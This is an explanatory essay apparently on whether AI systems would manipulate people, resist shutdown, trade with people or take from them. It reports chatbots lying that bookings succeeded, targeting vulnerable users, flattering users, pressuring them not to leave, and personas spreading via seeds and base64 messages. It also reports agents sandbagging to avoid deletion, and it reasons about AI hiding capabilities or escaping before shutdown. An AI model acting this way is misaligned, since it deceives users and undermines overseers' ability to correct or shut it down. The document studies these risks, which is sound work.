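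But a manager has more reason to check an agent's claims than a volunteer has to check a stranger's, and more chances to catch false ones. In the quiz experiment, Liu and colleagues looked at people who had stayed confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. They went along with Claude 73% of the time before this happened and 61% afterwards. The same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference.

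## Would AI systems manipulate people for ends of their own?

People control the money, electricity and off switches that AI agents depend on, so an agent could gain a lot by influencing people. In October 2023, an interviewer asked Geoffrey Hinton why people couldn't just turn off AI systems that became malevolent. Hinton replied, "They will be able to manipulate people," according to CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023). He expected the systems to have learned how from novels, Machiavelli and the history of political scheming.

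An AI system would need both the ability and a motive to manipulate people for ends of its own. Experiments on persuasion give good evidence of the ability, at least in text conversations, but a system that could persuade people not to shut it down might have no reason to try.

How far it got would also depend on who controls the switch. Suppose three people are in charge of an agent, and it has an even chance of persuading each of them to leave it running. If any one of them can shut it down, it has to persuade all three, which it manages one time in eight. If all three must agree to a shutdown, persuading one is enough, and it succeeds seven times in eight. (This assumes that they make up their minds separately.)

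### Instructions, training and plans

Suppose a customer tries to cancel a subscription to an AI companion, and it replies that it will be lonely. This could happen for at least three reasons:

- The company told it to hold on to customers.
- Nobody told it to, but its training rewarded replies that kept people talking or won their approval, and pleas like this one did.
- It has worked out that losing subscribers could get it shut down, and it is trying to prevent that.

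A manipulative message looks the same to the customer whether it comes from instructions, training or the AI system's own plan, but only in the last case is the system manipulating people for ends of its own. When a company or user gives the instructions, the ends are theirs, as when Google DeepMind's researchers told Gemini to use manipulative tactics. In the staged blackmail tests, the agent came closer to acting on its own plan, though the researchers had arranged the crisis that made blackmail useful. Manipulation that comes from training is harder to classify because it can arise without anyone planning it.

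### How a chatbot learns to please

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed how this can happen. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that behaved well in nearly all of their test situations, and repeated a simple cycle:

1. The model chats with a large number of users, played by other language models.
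2. The users give its replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down.
3. Training makes replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the others less likely.
4. The updated model chats with users again.

A model's replies vary at random, so some are slightly more flattering or less honest than others. If those replies win more approval, the next version produces more of them, and the small changes add up. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

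In one set of conversations, users asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to react badly when told about it, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through. Williams and colleagues then used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lying stopped, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. This behavior is harder to catch because a considerate travel agent might ask the same question.

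In conversations resembling therapy, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of users vulnerable, meaning that these users would reward the chatbot for encouraging something harmful, such as drug use. The chatbot still learned to encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

| The chatbot's behaviour | Approval from the 98% | Approval from the 2% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible with everyone | 90% | 20% | 88.6% |
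| Harmful with everyone | 10% | 90% | 11.6% |
| Harmful only with the vulnerable | 90% | 90% | 90.0% |

Targeting scores just 1.4 points higher, but training pushes towards any improvement, however small. The average also hides the harm. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the model's test scores but didn't help much in the therapy conversations, even when those examples made up 75% of the data.

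No real person took part in these experiments, and the models were small even for 2024. But in April 2025, a milder version of the problem reached the public. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the combined effect of this and other changes was to weaken the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

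Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the update was slightly off. The company released it anyway because its measurements looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Both results are what one would expect if the update's fault was that it made the model too likeable. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

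Companies that sell AI companions have a further reason to reward attention, because they earn money from subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user who chats briefly with a companion and then says goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. On five of them, an average of 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye used guilt, curiosity or other emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never used such pressure, so companion chatbots can evidently work without it.

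De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye. Those who got a polite farewell stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. Those whose companion replied that it had one more thing to say stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Curiosity and anger explained the extra messages, but enjoyment didn't. In a sample of conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, three-quarters of people repeated that they were leaving.

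The apps' replies alone can't show whether a company asked for this behaviour, training produced it, or a chatbot was playing a clingy character. In all three cases, the company benefits from the extra attention, though perhaps not for long, since De Freitas and colleagues also found that these tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app.

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when users like the model. Its later models have safeguards that discourage the kind of relationship some people had with GPT-4o. But user ratings are still tempting to train on because they are free and plentiful. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

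### Personas that people spread

The case closest to the argument about resources also involves GPT-4o. In 2025, Adele Lopez looked through hundreds and possibly thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, that people were using to post on behalf of a chatbot persona, a character the chatbot keeps up in conversation. Lopez described the pattern that September in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*.

It typically began when someone reported that their chatbot had "awakened". The persona had a name, claimed to be conscious in its own way, and wrote at length about spirals and recursion. The user's earlier interests disappeared from the account, which filled up with the persona's writing. In about 30% of cases, according to CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, a follow-up that Lopez wrote in March 2026, the pair then started a project. They might:

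- publish "seeds", which are prompts that bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot (Lopez tried a few on GPT-5, and about half worked);
- write "spores", which record one persona in enough detail to recreate it, if necessary on another company's model;
- campaign for AI rights, typically including rights to exist and to keep memories.

Some users also hoped that their posts would end up in the training data of future models.

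These people gave their time to keep a persona going and to make more like it, which looks a lot like an AI system recruiting help. Lopez considers several explanations, including a clumsy first attempt at takeover, but finds it most likely that the personas mostly spread as parasites do, harming many of their users without malice.

Lopez's main evidence that the personas might be pursuing aims of their own is that people with very different interests ended up posting about the same themes. But most of these people were talking to copies of one model, which can be expected to write similar things. Lopez also found two personas exchanging messages in base64, an encoding that people can't read at a glance but can decode in seconds. The messages included rules against violence and a schedule for spreading the persona through three posts a day on X. Such a schedule might come from a persona that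 has a plan or from a chatbot playing a character that has one.

### Spreading without a plan

A cold virus spreads by making people cough, although it has no plan. The text that produces the personas could spread in a similar way, with the persona, like the cough, being a symptom that helps it reach the next person. A persona could then be friendly, and even sincere, while the text takes over a large part of someone's life.

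Selection could favor personas that get people to preserve them, even if no persona planned it. Suppose chatbots produce a million personas, and 1% of them happen to ask the user to save them. Users save 5% of those that ask and 0.01% of those that don't. That leaves about 500 personas that asked and 99 that didn't, so more than 80% of the survivors asked to be saved. Anyone who studied only the survivors would conclude that personas have a strong wish to live.

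In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) produced self-spreading ideas through this kind of selection. They had a language model repeatedly rewrite prompts, kept the versions that spread best among AI agents, and tested them on teams of agents sharing a coding project. Whatever the prompts promoted, from whale conservation to AI supremacy, they tended to develop the same vocabulary of consciousness, persistence and resonance, which closely resembles the language of the texts Lopez collected. The resemblance may not come from selection alone, because the model that rewrote the prompts could have learned to associate such language with ideas that spread.

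Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited. The AI supremacy prompt spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash but not among those running on GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding a brief warning to an agent's instructions made the agent almost immune.

A persona can also survive in training data without the AI acting to preserve it. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot became famous for an erratic persona called Sydney, and people wrote a great deal about it. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) describes how the instruction "You are Sydney" now produces a version of that persona in models from several companies, most of them trained after those texts appeared.

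The comparison with parasites has limits. Biological parasites change slowly through inherited mutations, whereas a chatbot can rewrite a seed completely in one step, and its developer can remove the habit that made seeds work. If selection were shaping the personas strongly, they would probably also have split by now into varieties suited to different audiences, as parasites specialise in different hosts.

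The timing suggests that one model's behavior mattered more. The personas became common in early April 2025, a few weeks before the sycophantic update, so the update can't have started the trend. Lopez suspects an earlier GPT-4o update, from late March. About half of the accounts Lopez was tracking stopped posting such material after August 2025, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. But OpenAI restored the model to paying customers within days, so its absence can't fully explain the decline.

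### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI restored GPT-4o because its users protested. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts on X that used the hashtag #Keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes. Some wrote about it as if a friend had died, while others complained that a tool they had built their business around had disappeared without notice.

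Many also objected to having no say. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to include demands for rights or fair treatment (28% compared with 15%). They weren't clearly more likely to express grief or betrayal.

GPT-4o seems to have written some of the pleas for its return. CivAI quotes an OpenAI employee, known online as roon, who received many private messages asking for the model back and thought that GPT-4o had clearly written a lot of them. The messages fit Hinton's prediction, but people who used GPT-4o for most of their writing would probably use it for a complaint to OpenAI too. The messages would be much stronger evidence if GPT-4o had raised the subject and suggested sending them.

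The campaign kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that this could be about 100,000 people. Users protested again, but OpenAI removed the model anyway. Some tried to build replacements at home, using GPT-4o to train them.

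OpenAI continued to sell software developers access to GPT-4o, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that this will end in January 2027. The campaign was still going in October 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). One supporter had by then proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, which would let people run it themselves and leave OpenAI unable to switch off every copy.

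### Other explanations

Attachment could explain most of this even if the model has no aims of its own. The psychiatrist Andrew Gerber told Quiroz-Gutierrez that people form strong feelings even for cars and houses, so it isn't surprising that they do for chatbots. A lonely person may also get something from a chatbot that nobody else provides.

People may also have been trying to help. A commenter on Lopez's post argued that anyone who believed a conscious being was in distress might post strange texts on its behalf, and that this would be misguided altruism rather than parasitism. Lopez replied that an ant infected by a parasite might feel happy too, and that the personas had also given many users an inflated sense of their own importance. The commenter's point still matters for predicting what will spread, because someone who thought the texts were meaningless would have had no reason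 to pass them on.

OpenAI had a commercial reason to bring GPT-4o back, since some of the people asking for it were paying customers. It withdrew the model permanently once few of them were left. This fits a company weighing revenue against costs better than one influenced by a chatbot.

Striking cases also attract attention out of proportion to their number. If Lopez saw 1,000 affected accounts, that would be two per million weekly ChatGPT users in the spring of 2025. Even if the true number were a hundred times higher, it would be one user in 5,000. The posts that Lai studied came from only 381 accounts, and few people would use the hashtag #Keep4o unless they cared about the model.

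Attachment and training are compatible explanations. OpenAI's training took account of whether users liked a model's replies, so it may have helped produce the warmth that people became attached to. Their affection then made the model harder to withdraw, which delayed its shutdown. Each of these steps can be explained without assuming a plan to cause the delay.

### What would show an aim of the system's own?

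Researchers first need to decide which behaviors to count. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) defines resisting shutdown broadly, including playing on the user's guilt and getting the user to argue against the decision. Comforting the user and accepting the shutdown don't count. Many of Lopez's personas meet this definition, but so would a chatbot acting out a story.

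Asking an AI system about its motives won't settle whether it manipulates people for ends of its own. CivAI quotes a user who believed for six months that ChatGPT might be conscious, then confronted it. ChatGPT answered that it had been trying to please, but Lopez suspects that this answer was also an attempt to please. A model's written reasoning isn't much more reliable. When Williams and colleagues let their trained chatbot reason before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so the reasoning didn't reveal what had caused the behaviour.

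It would be more informative to change the situation and see whether the manipulation continues. Each explanation predicts something different:

| What researchers change | If it follows instructions | If it learned to win approval | If it has its own aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| They remove any instruction to keep users | It stops | It continues | It continues |
| The user clearly dislikes being pressured | It continues | It stops | It tries another approach |
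| A different model will be shut down instead | It continues | It continues | It mostly stops |

Real systems won't fit the table exactly. An agent's aims might extend to other models, and training for approval could give a model an aim that persists without approval. But if a system tried a new approach whenever one failed, even though this lowered its ratings, and made this effort only when its own operation was at stake, its behavior would be hard to explain unless it had an end of its own.

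None of the evidence about GPT-4o comes from a comparison like this. The nearest result is from the SURVAIVAL tests, where agents deliberately gave wrong answers far more often when a high score would get them deleted. That suggests some models respond to consequences for themselves, but the agents were hiding their abilities, which is different from persuading someone to keep them running.

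## Would powerful AI systems trade with people or take from them?

An agent that wants more servers could trade for them, seize them, or persuade their owner to give them up. If powerful AI systems mostly paid for what they used, the conflict of interest in the argument's first three steps would be ordinary economic competition, which can still hurt people but gives them something in exchange.

### The case for trade

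Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that anyone who takes things by force has to spend resources on weapons, may destroy much of what they hoped to gain, and may lose the fight. A buyer avoids these problems. A data centre is also worth more if the technicians who maintain it are alive and willing to work.

Most people who want money don't rob banks. Thorstad gave moral reasons for this, which an AI system might not share. But robbery is also a poor way to make a living when victims resist and the police investigate.

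Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade makes groups more peaceful. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. These results come from people who had something to offer each other and were fairly evenly matched, which might not be true of people and AI systems for long. Even between people, trade doesn't always prevent war, as Britain and Germany traded heavily before they went to war in 1914.

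There may also be enough resources for everyone, as Tipler argued in his objection about resources in space. Most of the Earth's metal lies deeper than any mine, and the Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light.

### The case for taking

Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a "jungle" economy, in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker at no cost, and the weak can't join forces. Gans then adds an AI system whose goal is to make paperclips. If it is stronger than every person and has a use for every unit of resources, it takes everything.

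This follows almost directly from the assumptions, but it shows that two conditions both have to hold. A strong AI system that needed only certain metals would leave other resources alone, at least until it found a way to use them.

Gans then drops the assumption that the AI system is strong from the start and has it use the resources it takes to gain power. Suppose ten people hold 10 units each. Overpowering the weakest requires no resources, the next requires 3 units, the one after that 6, and so on. The AI system stops after four people, because overpowering the fifth would require 12 units and yield only 10. If better technology cut these requirements to a third, even the tenth person would require only 9 units, and the AI system would take everything. An AI system could therefore live alongside people for years, then overpower them once doing so required few enough resources.

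The ban on joining forces helps the AI system a great deal. If the ten people could defend themselves together, the system would have to overpower all of them at once, with no resources to use.

Gans also gives a reason why the AI system might choose to stay weak. If it can improve itself only by building specialised AI systems with goals of their own, a specialist in gaining power would become stronger than its maker and use every resource to gain more power, leaving none for paperclips. The paperclip maker would have the same control problem that people have with AI, so it wouldn't build the specialist and would have to trade for its steel.

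As Gans acknowledges, the argument fails if an AI system can become more powerful without changing its goals. It might be able to do this by running more copies of itself. The argument also covers only what AI systems choose to build, while companies are already building stronger agents for their own reasons. Gans also concludes that voluntary trade can't leave people worse off, but an AI system that buys electricity can raise other people's bills.

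Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in a 2024 essay to the argument that space has room for everyone. A superintelligence would have to give up about 0.000000045% of the Sun's output to leave the Earth its sunlight. The same share of a $170 billion fortune, roughly what the businessman Bernard Arnault had, is $77. Arnault could easily afford to give you $77, but you can't count on getting it. Likewise, an agent that is indifferent to people would need a reason to give up even a tiny share of its resources for them.

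This is a good reply to anyone who relies on the size of space alone, but an AI would need only a very weak reason to spare people. It might spare them if it cared about them even slightly, or if it saw a risk in attacking. If it already had the rest of the Sun's output and would lose everything in a failed attack, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure would outweigh the gain from taking Earth's share.

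That protection would begin only once an agent could leave the Earth, though. Until then, sparing people's share would mean giving up much of the energy within its reach. The agent might also attack for reasons unrelated to sunlight, such as to stop people from building a rival.

### Ants, bees and conquered peoples

People don't trade with ants, and some writers expect AI systems to treat people the same way. Katja Grace has replied that ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning places we can't reach, and that we don't hire them because we can't explain the job or agree on a price. AI systems can talk to people, so the comparison fails on communication, which matters most for trade. But even if we could talk to ants, we wouldn't hire them if a machine did the same work for less.

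In return for their work, bees get what keeps them productive, much like the domesticated people in Samuel Butler's letter. Beekeepers house them and treat their diseases, but take part of their honey and collect the farmers' payments for pollination. Unlike bees, people can work out what their labour is worth and refuse to work, which gives them a better bargaining position for as long as anyone needs their labour.

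Conquered peoples are a closer comparison because both sides could negotiate. European colonists in North America bought furs from Native nations and signed treaties with them, then broke many of those treaties once they were strong enough. Being able to trade and make agreements doesn't guarantee safety when one side's power is growing.

The comparison may still be too pessimistic, because colonists and many of the people already living there wanted the same land for farming, while AI systems have no use for crops. It may also be too optimistic, because the colonists were human and some of them objected to the conquest on moral grounds. They also couldn't double their numbers in a week, as AI systems might.

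### Why a deal can fail

If fighting wastes resources, both sides should be able to find a peaceful split that they prefer to war. The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why wars happen anyway, and Salib and Goldstein apply his answer to people and AI systems. In their example, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, so each expects 40% from fighting. Both would do better with any peaceful split that gives each side more than 40%.

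A deal can fail if the two sides misjudge each other's strength. If each believes it has a 70% chance of winning the same war, each expects 56% of the resources from fighting, and no split can give both that much. AI systems may be especially hard to judge because their abilities change with every new version, and some agents in the SURVAIVAL tests hid what they could do. Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems a general right to privacy partly for this reason.

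A deal can also fail when both sides know exactly how strong they are, if one of them can't be trusted to keep its promise later. Suppose people and an AI system have 100 units to share in each of two periods. They can fight in either period, and if they do, each side loses 10 units and the winner takes everything from then on. The AI system would win with a probability of 0.3 in the first period and 0.9 in the second.

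If people fight now, they expect

$$0.7 \times 200 - 10 = 130.$$

If people wait, the AI system can expect $0.9 \times 100 - 10 = 80$ from fighting in the second period, so it won't accept less than 80. People can get at most all 100 units now and 20 later, for a total of 120, which is less than they can expect from attacking.

Yet both sides would prefer a deal. The AI system expects only $0.3 \times 200 - 10 = 50$ from a fight now, so a split of 140 for people and 60 for itself would leave both better off. But at least 40 of the people's 140 units would have to come in the second period. By then the AI system could expect 80 from fighting, which is more than the 60 it agreed to. People can foresee this, so they can't rely on its promise.

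Salib and Goldstein call this a Thucydides Trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of the growing power of Athens. They count shutting an AI system down or retraining it as an attack, so the "war" could consist of a company deleting a model. In the example, attacking is the right decision for people unless they can make the promise binding. The danger is that the AI system can work this out too, which would give it a reason to hide how fast it was improving or to escape before anyone acted.

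More generally, people in the two-period example do better by attacking if

$$p_2 - 2p_1 > \frac{2c}{100},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the AI system's chances of winning now and later, and $c$ is what fighting costs each side. With $p_1$ at 0.3 and $c$ at 10, they have no reason to attack if $p_2$ is 0.8 or less. They also have none if $p_2$ stays at 0.9 but fighting costs each side 15 or more.

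Slower growth in AI power would therefore help, and so would increasing what an AI system would lose by fighting. Salib and Goldstein mention a "dead hand", a mechanism that would destroy resources the AI system values if the AI system took over. In the example, the dead hand would have to raise the AI system's loss from fighting in the second period from 10 to at least 20. But it could also go off by mistake, and a capable AI system might disable it first.

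A longer future makes the problem much worse, because the winner keeps everything for so long that the losses from a single fight hardly matter. If there were nine later periods instead of one, people could expect 690 units from fighting now and at most 200 from waiting.

### Would property rights keep the peace?

Salib and Goldstein argue that present law pushes people and AI systems towards conflict. An AI system is its owner's property. The owner can delete it at will, and no court will enforce a bargain it makes. They describe the result with these made-up payoffs:

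| | People leave the AI system alone | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI system leaves people alone** | 3,000 each | AI system 0, people 5,000 |
| **The AI system attacks** | AI system 5,000, people 0 | 1,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. So both attack and end up with 1,000, when they could have had 3,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein accept that other payoffs are possible and would lead to a different game.

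A contract not to attack wouldn't solve the problem, because if one side broke it and won, the other would have no court left to sue in. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that giving AI systems a right not to be deleted would help much. People would have to give something up to grant that right, and it would create nothing new to share, so an AI system would expect people to withdraw it once it became inconvenient.

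They propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. An AI system could then design a vaccine in return for some compute to use as it liked. Ordinary courts can enforce a deal of that size, and both sides gain from it. In their model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each side has gained more than the 5,000 that a successful surprise attack would bring.

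This calculation values a gain in the distant future the same as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later gains would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed. But if each exchange counted for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only $3/0.001 = 3{,}000$, and trade would never be worth as much as the attack. For trade to match the attack, the discount can be at most 0.06% per exchange. At one exchange a week, that is about 3% a year, so the agent would have to be quite patient. At a thousand exchanges a day, even a very impatient agent would prefer to trade. So the argument works only if the AI system trades very often or is patient.

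The trade must also have no known end. If both sides knew which exchange would be the last, each would want to attack just before it, and because each would expect this of the other, they would attack earlier still. An AI system that knew it would one day be able to win without losses, and would then need nothing from people, would know that the trade was going to end.

Salib and Goldstein think that point could be a long way off, because comparative advantage can make people worth hiring even when AI systems are better at everything. They make an exception for an AI system limited mainly by energy, which people also need. Such a system would have a strong incentive to take over the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They hope that a very capable system would solve its energy shortage, perhaps with fusion, and be limited by chips instead.

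People and AI systems could still attack each other even if trade would be the best outcome for both, because a side that expects an attack is better off striking first. Giving AI systems rights would help by signalling that people intend to trade.

They also argue that rights which create new wealth avoid the Thucydides Trap. In the two-period example, a small gain is enough. If trade adds 5 units per period and fighting would end it, people can get up to 130 by waiting, as much as they expect from attacking. With nine later periods, however, trade would have to add 49 units per period, nearly half of what there is to share without it, and people would have to keep the whole gain. Trade makes waiting more attractive, but it may not be enough if people expect to be weak for a long time.

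### Compute as leverage

An AI system that expects to be deleted whatever it does has nothing to lose by breaking the law. If it owned property, a court could take that property as a penalty. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) build on this idea in *How to Count AIs*, proposing a new legal entity called the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", which identifiable people would own and AI systems would run. An A-corp could hold money and compute, sign contracts and face lawsuits.

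An AI system would act for an A-corp by using a digital key. It could give other AI systems more limited permissions, such as making purchases of up to $100. Sellers could check a public registry to see which A-corp they were dealing with and what its agent was allowed to do. If the A-corp broke a contract or injured someone, a court could confiscate its assets or dissolve it. An agent that needs compute for everything it does has a reason to avoid losing it, so Arbel and colleagues treat instrumental convergence as a way to control AI systems, although it is usually cited as a reason to fear them.

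The threat of confiscation deters ordinary crime better when an agent has more to lose. Suppose an agent could gain 30 units of compute through fraud but would lose everything if caught. If it controls 100 units, it gains on average only if the chance of getting caught is below 23%. If it controls 10 units, it gains on average if the chance is below 75%, and if it controls nothing, it gains on average at any chance below 100%. The threat doesn't deter a takeover that the agent expects to succeed, because no court would be left to confiscate anything.

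Arbel and colleagues also expect the scheme to make escape less useful. An AI system that secretly copied its weights to another computer would still need compute to run the copy. They compare weights without compute to DNA in a test tube. Many sellers would refuse to deal with an unregistered copy because, unlike an A-corp, it couldn't be sued if it didn't pay.

But a copy that can't buy compute might steal it. Agents have already broken into other organisations' systems during tests that went wrong. Some sellers would also prefer not to check who is buying. Arbel and colleagues want to make registration compulsory for AI agents that do business, and to punish firms that don't check for it. Sellers in countries without such rules could undercut firms that have to follow them, and Arbel and colleagues concede that international agreement would be slow.

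Another difficulty is that people own the A-corp and can withdraw all its money as dividends, so the threat of confiscation affects an AI system only to the extent that its own goals depend on the A-corp's assets. An owner might let a productive system use some compute for its own goals, as a kind of salary, but could stop at any time. Letting AI systems own property outright would make the promised reward more secure but give people less control.

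### Could the rights make AI systems too strong?

An AI system that can keep what it earns can buy chips, pay people to work for it and fund research into a stronger version of itself. Property rights meant to prevent conflict could therefore help the system win a war against people.

Salib and Goldstein reply by dividing AI systems according to their power. People can control weak systems whether or not those systems have rights. Rights also make no difference for a system strong enough to defeat people at almost no risk, because it will do as it likes ("We are dead either way"). Rights matter for the systems in between, and in most of those cases they expect the incentive to trade to outweigh the added power that rights give the systems.

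The difficult case is a system that would be dangerous if it had more money. Salib and Goldstein answer that such a system isn't weak, because even without rights it could try to get resources by persuading people or copying itself across the internet. But it might fail. With rights, it could save openly, and the courts would protect its savings.

In the two-period example, suppose the AI system's later chance of winning would be 0.75 without property and 0.9 with it. People would have a reason to attack only in the second case. Unless gains from trade offset the AI system's higher chance of winning, granting it property rights would cause the conflict they were supposed to prevent.

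Salib and Goldstein would limit this danger by denying AI systems the right to improve themselves or reproduce. They would also let an AI system own property only if it didn't use its wealth to become better able to harm people. That could keep its chance of winning a conflict low enough for peace, but money is easy to redirect. To enforce the condition, people would have to know what AI systems were doing with their compute, and that knowledge would already make the systems much easier to control.

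AI systems could also outgrow people without any fighting. Arbel and colleagues respond that governments could tax A-corps and share out the proceeds, and that voters could keep A-corps out of critical sectors or limit their size. These are real powers, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that people would be gradually disempowered because governments that no longer needed them would stop serving them.

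Arbel and colleagues also expect A-corps that profit from the legal order to help defend it against one that turns on people. This is more plausible if the A-corps run on different models, because if most ran on copies of the same model, they might all turn on people at once. Arbel and colleagues suggest that voters could require developers to train their models in different ways, so that AI systems don't all have the same goals.

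AI systems' property rights would also be hard to take back. If people became alarmed at how much these systems owned and tried to confiscate it, the systems would see this as the start of an attack. Even a public debate about confiscation could give them a reason to act first, and by then they would have more resources to fight with.

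## How likely is the harm, and which precautions are worth their cost?

A government deciding how much to spend on preventing these outcomes would want to know how likely they are. No AI system has yet taken control of a country or priced its citizens out of electricity, so there are no past cases from which to calculate the odds. Researchers have instead split the argument into steps and estimated the probability of each, or asked large groups of experts for their estimates.

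### Multiplying the steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists six premises about the years up to 2070 that together lead to an existential catastrophe, loosely defined as an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could realistically be. Carlsmith gives each premise a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true, so multiplying the six gives the probability that all the premises are true.

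| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Raised | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can afford to build AI systems that plan, understand power, and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than safe ones, and still look attractive to use | 40% | 60% | 58% |
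| 4. Some of them seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 80% | 25% |
| 5. This grows until nearly everyone has permanently lost power | 40% | 60% | 5% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 40% |
| **Product** | **5.1%** | **14.2%** | **0.2%** |

The "raised" column shows the estimates of a hypothetical reader who is somewhat more worried about premises 3 to 5. Each of the three changes looks modest, but together they nearly triple the result. Carlsmith also tried low and high figures for the premises, which gave results from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

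The last column comes from superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, whom the firm Good Judgment asked to assess the same premises. They thought the early steps were more likely than Carlsmith did. They put the chance that people will have both the means and the motive to build such systems, and will find the dangerous ones much easier to build, at 42%, compared with Carlsmith's 21%. But they thought it very unlikely that a trillion dollars of damage would grow into a permanent loss of power.

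The disagreement is mostly about whether people would stop the harm once it had started. Carlsmith expects people to contain some failures, and thinks a frightening enough failure could lead to recalls, new laws or even worldwide bans. But an agent with long-term goals might behave well for years, until seeking power became worth the risk. Carlsmith also points to climate change as a case where clear warnings haven't been enough.

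Some of the uncertainty in the 2021 figures is gone. Companies now compete to sell AI agents, so the incentives to build them are hardly in doubt. Carlsmith lists persuasion among the tasks that bring power, and AI models have beaten champion debaters at it, at least in writing. If we set premises 1 and 2 to 100% and keep the others unchanged, Carlsmith's original result rises to 9.9%, the raised version to 27%, and the superforecasters' product to 0.3%. But the probabilities of the other premises might change too, because we have less time to learn how to control systems that arrive in the 2020s than systems that arrive in the 2060s.

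### What the multiplication can get wrong

A common complaint is that the premises aren't independent. Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional, so the arithmetic doesn't require independence, but it does require people to imagine properly that the earlier premises have come true. Suppose AI is either easy or hard to control, with even odds. If it is hard, premises 3, 4 and 5 each have a 90% chance of being true, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Someone who considers the premises separately will give each of them 50%, for a product of 12.5%. The correct answer is

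$$0.5 \times 0.9^3 + 0.5 \times 0.1^3 \approx 36.5\%,$$

because once premise 3 turns out to be true, we are probably in the world where control is hard.

The number of premises can also bias the result. People are reluctant to say 99%, and ten premises at 90% each come to only 35%. As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is only a modest reassurance, as Carlsmith admits to having become used to thinking in terms of the original six. The superforecasters show what may be the same bias. When they estimated the whole chain directly, they said 1%, about five times the product of their own figures. (Part of the gap may come from combining many people's answers, since group averages needn't multiply neatly.)

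A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, an online discussion of Carlsmith's work, objected that a 5% risk estimate implies 95% confidence that no such catastrophe will happen by 2070, which the commenter found far too confident. Carlsmith replied that assessing a claim without breaking it into steps also has dangers, because it can hide how many separate things have to go wrong.

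The chain also leaves out other routes to the same harm. Someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive, and Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for cases like this. The estimate also excludes catastrophes in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people, and an economy in which machines legally outbid people without any agent misbehaving.

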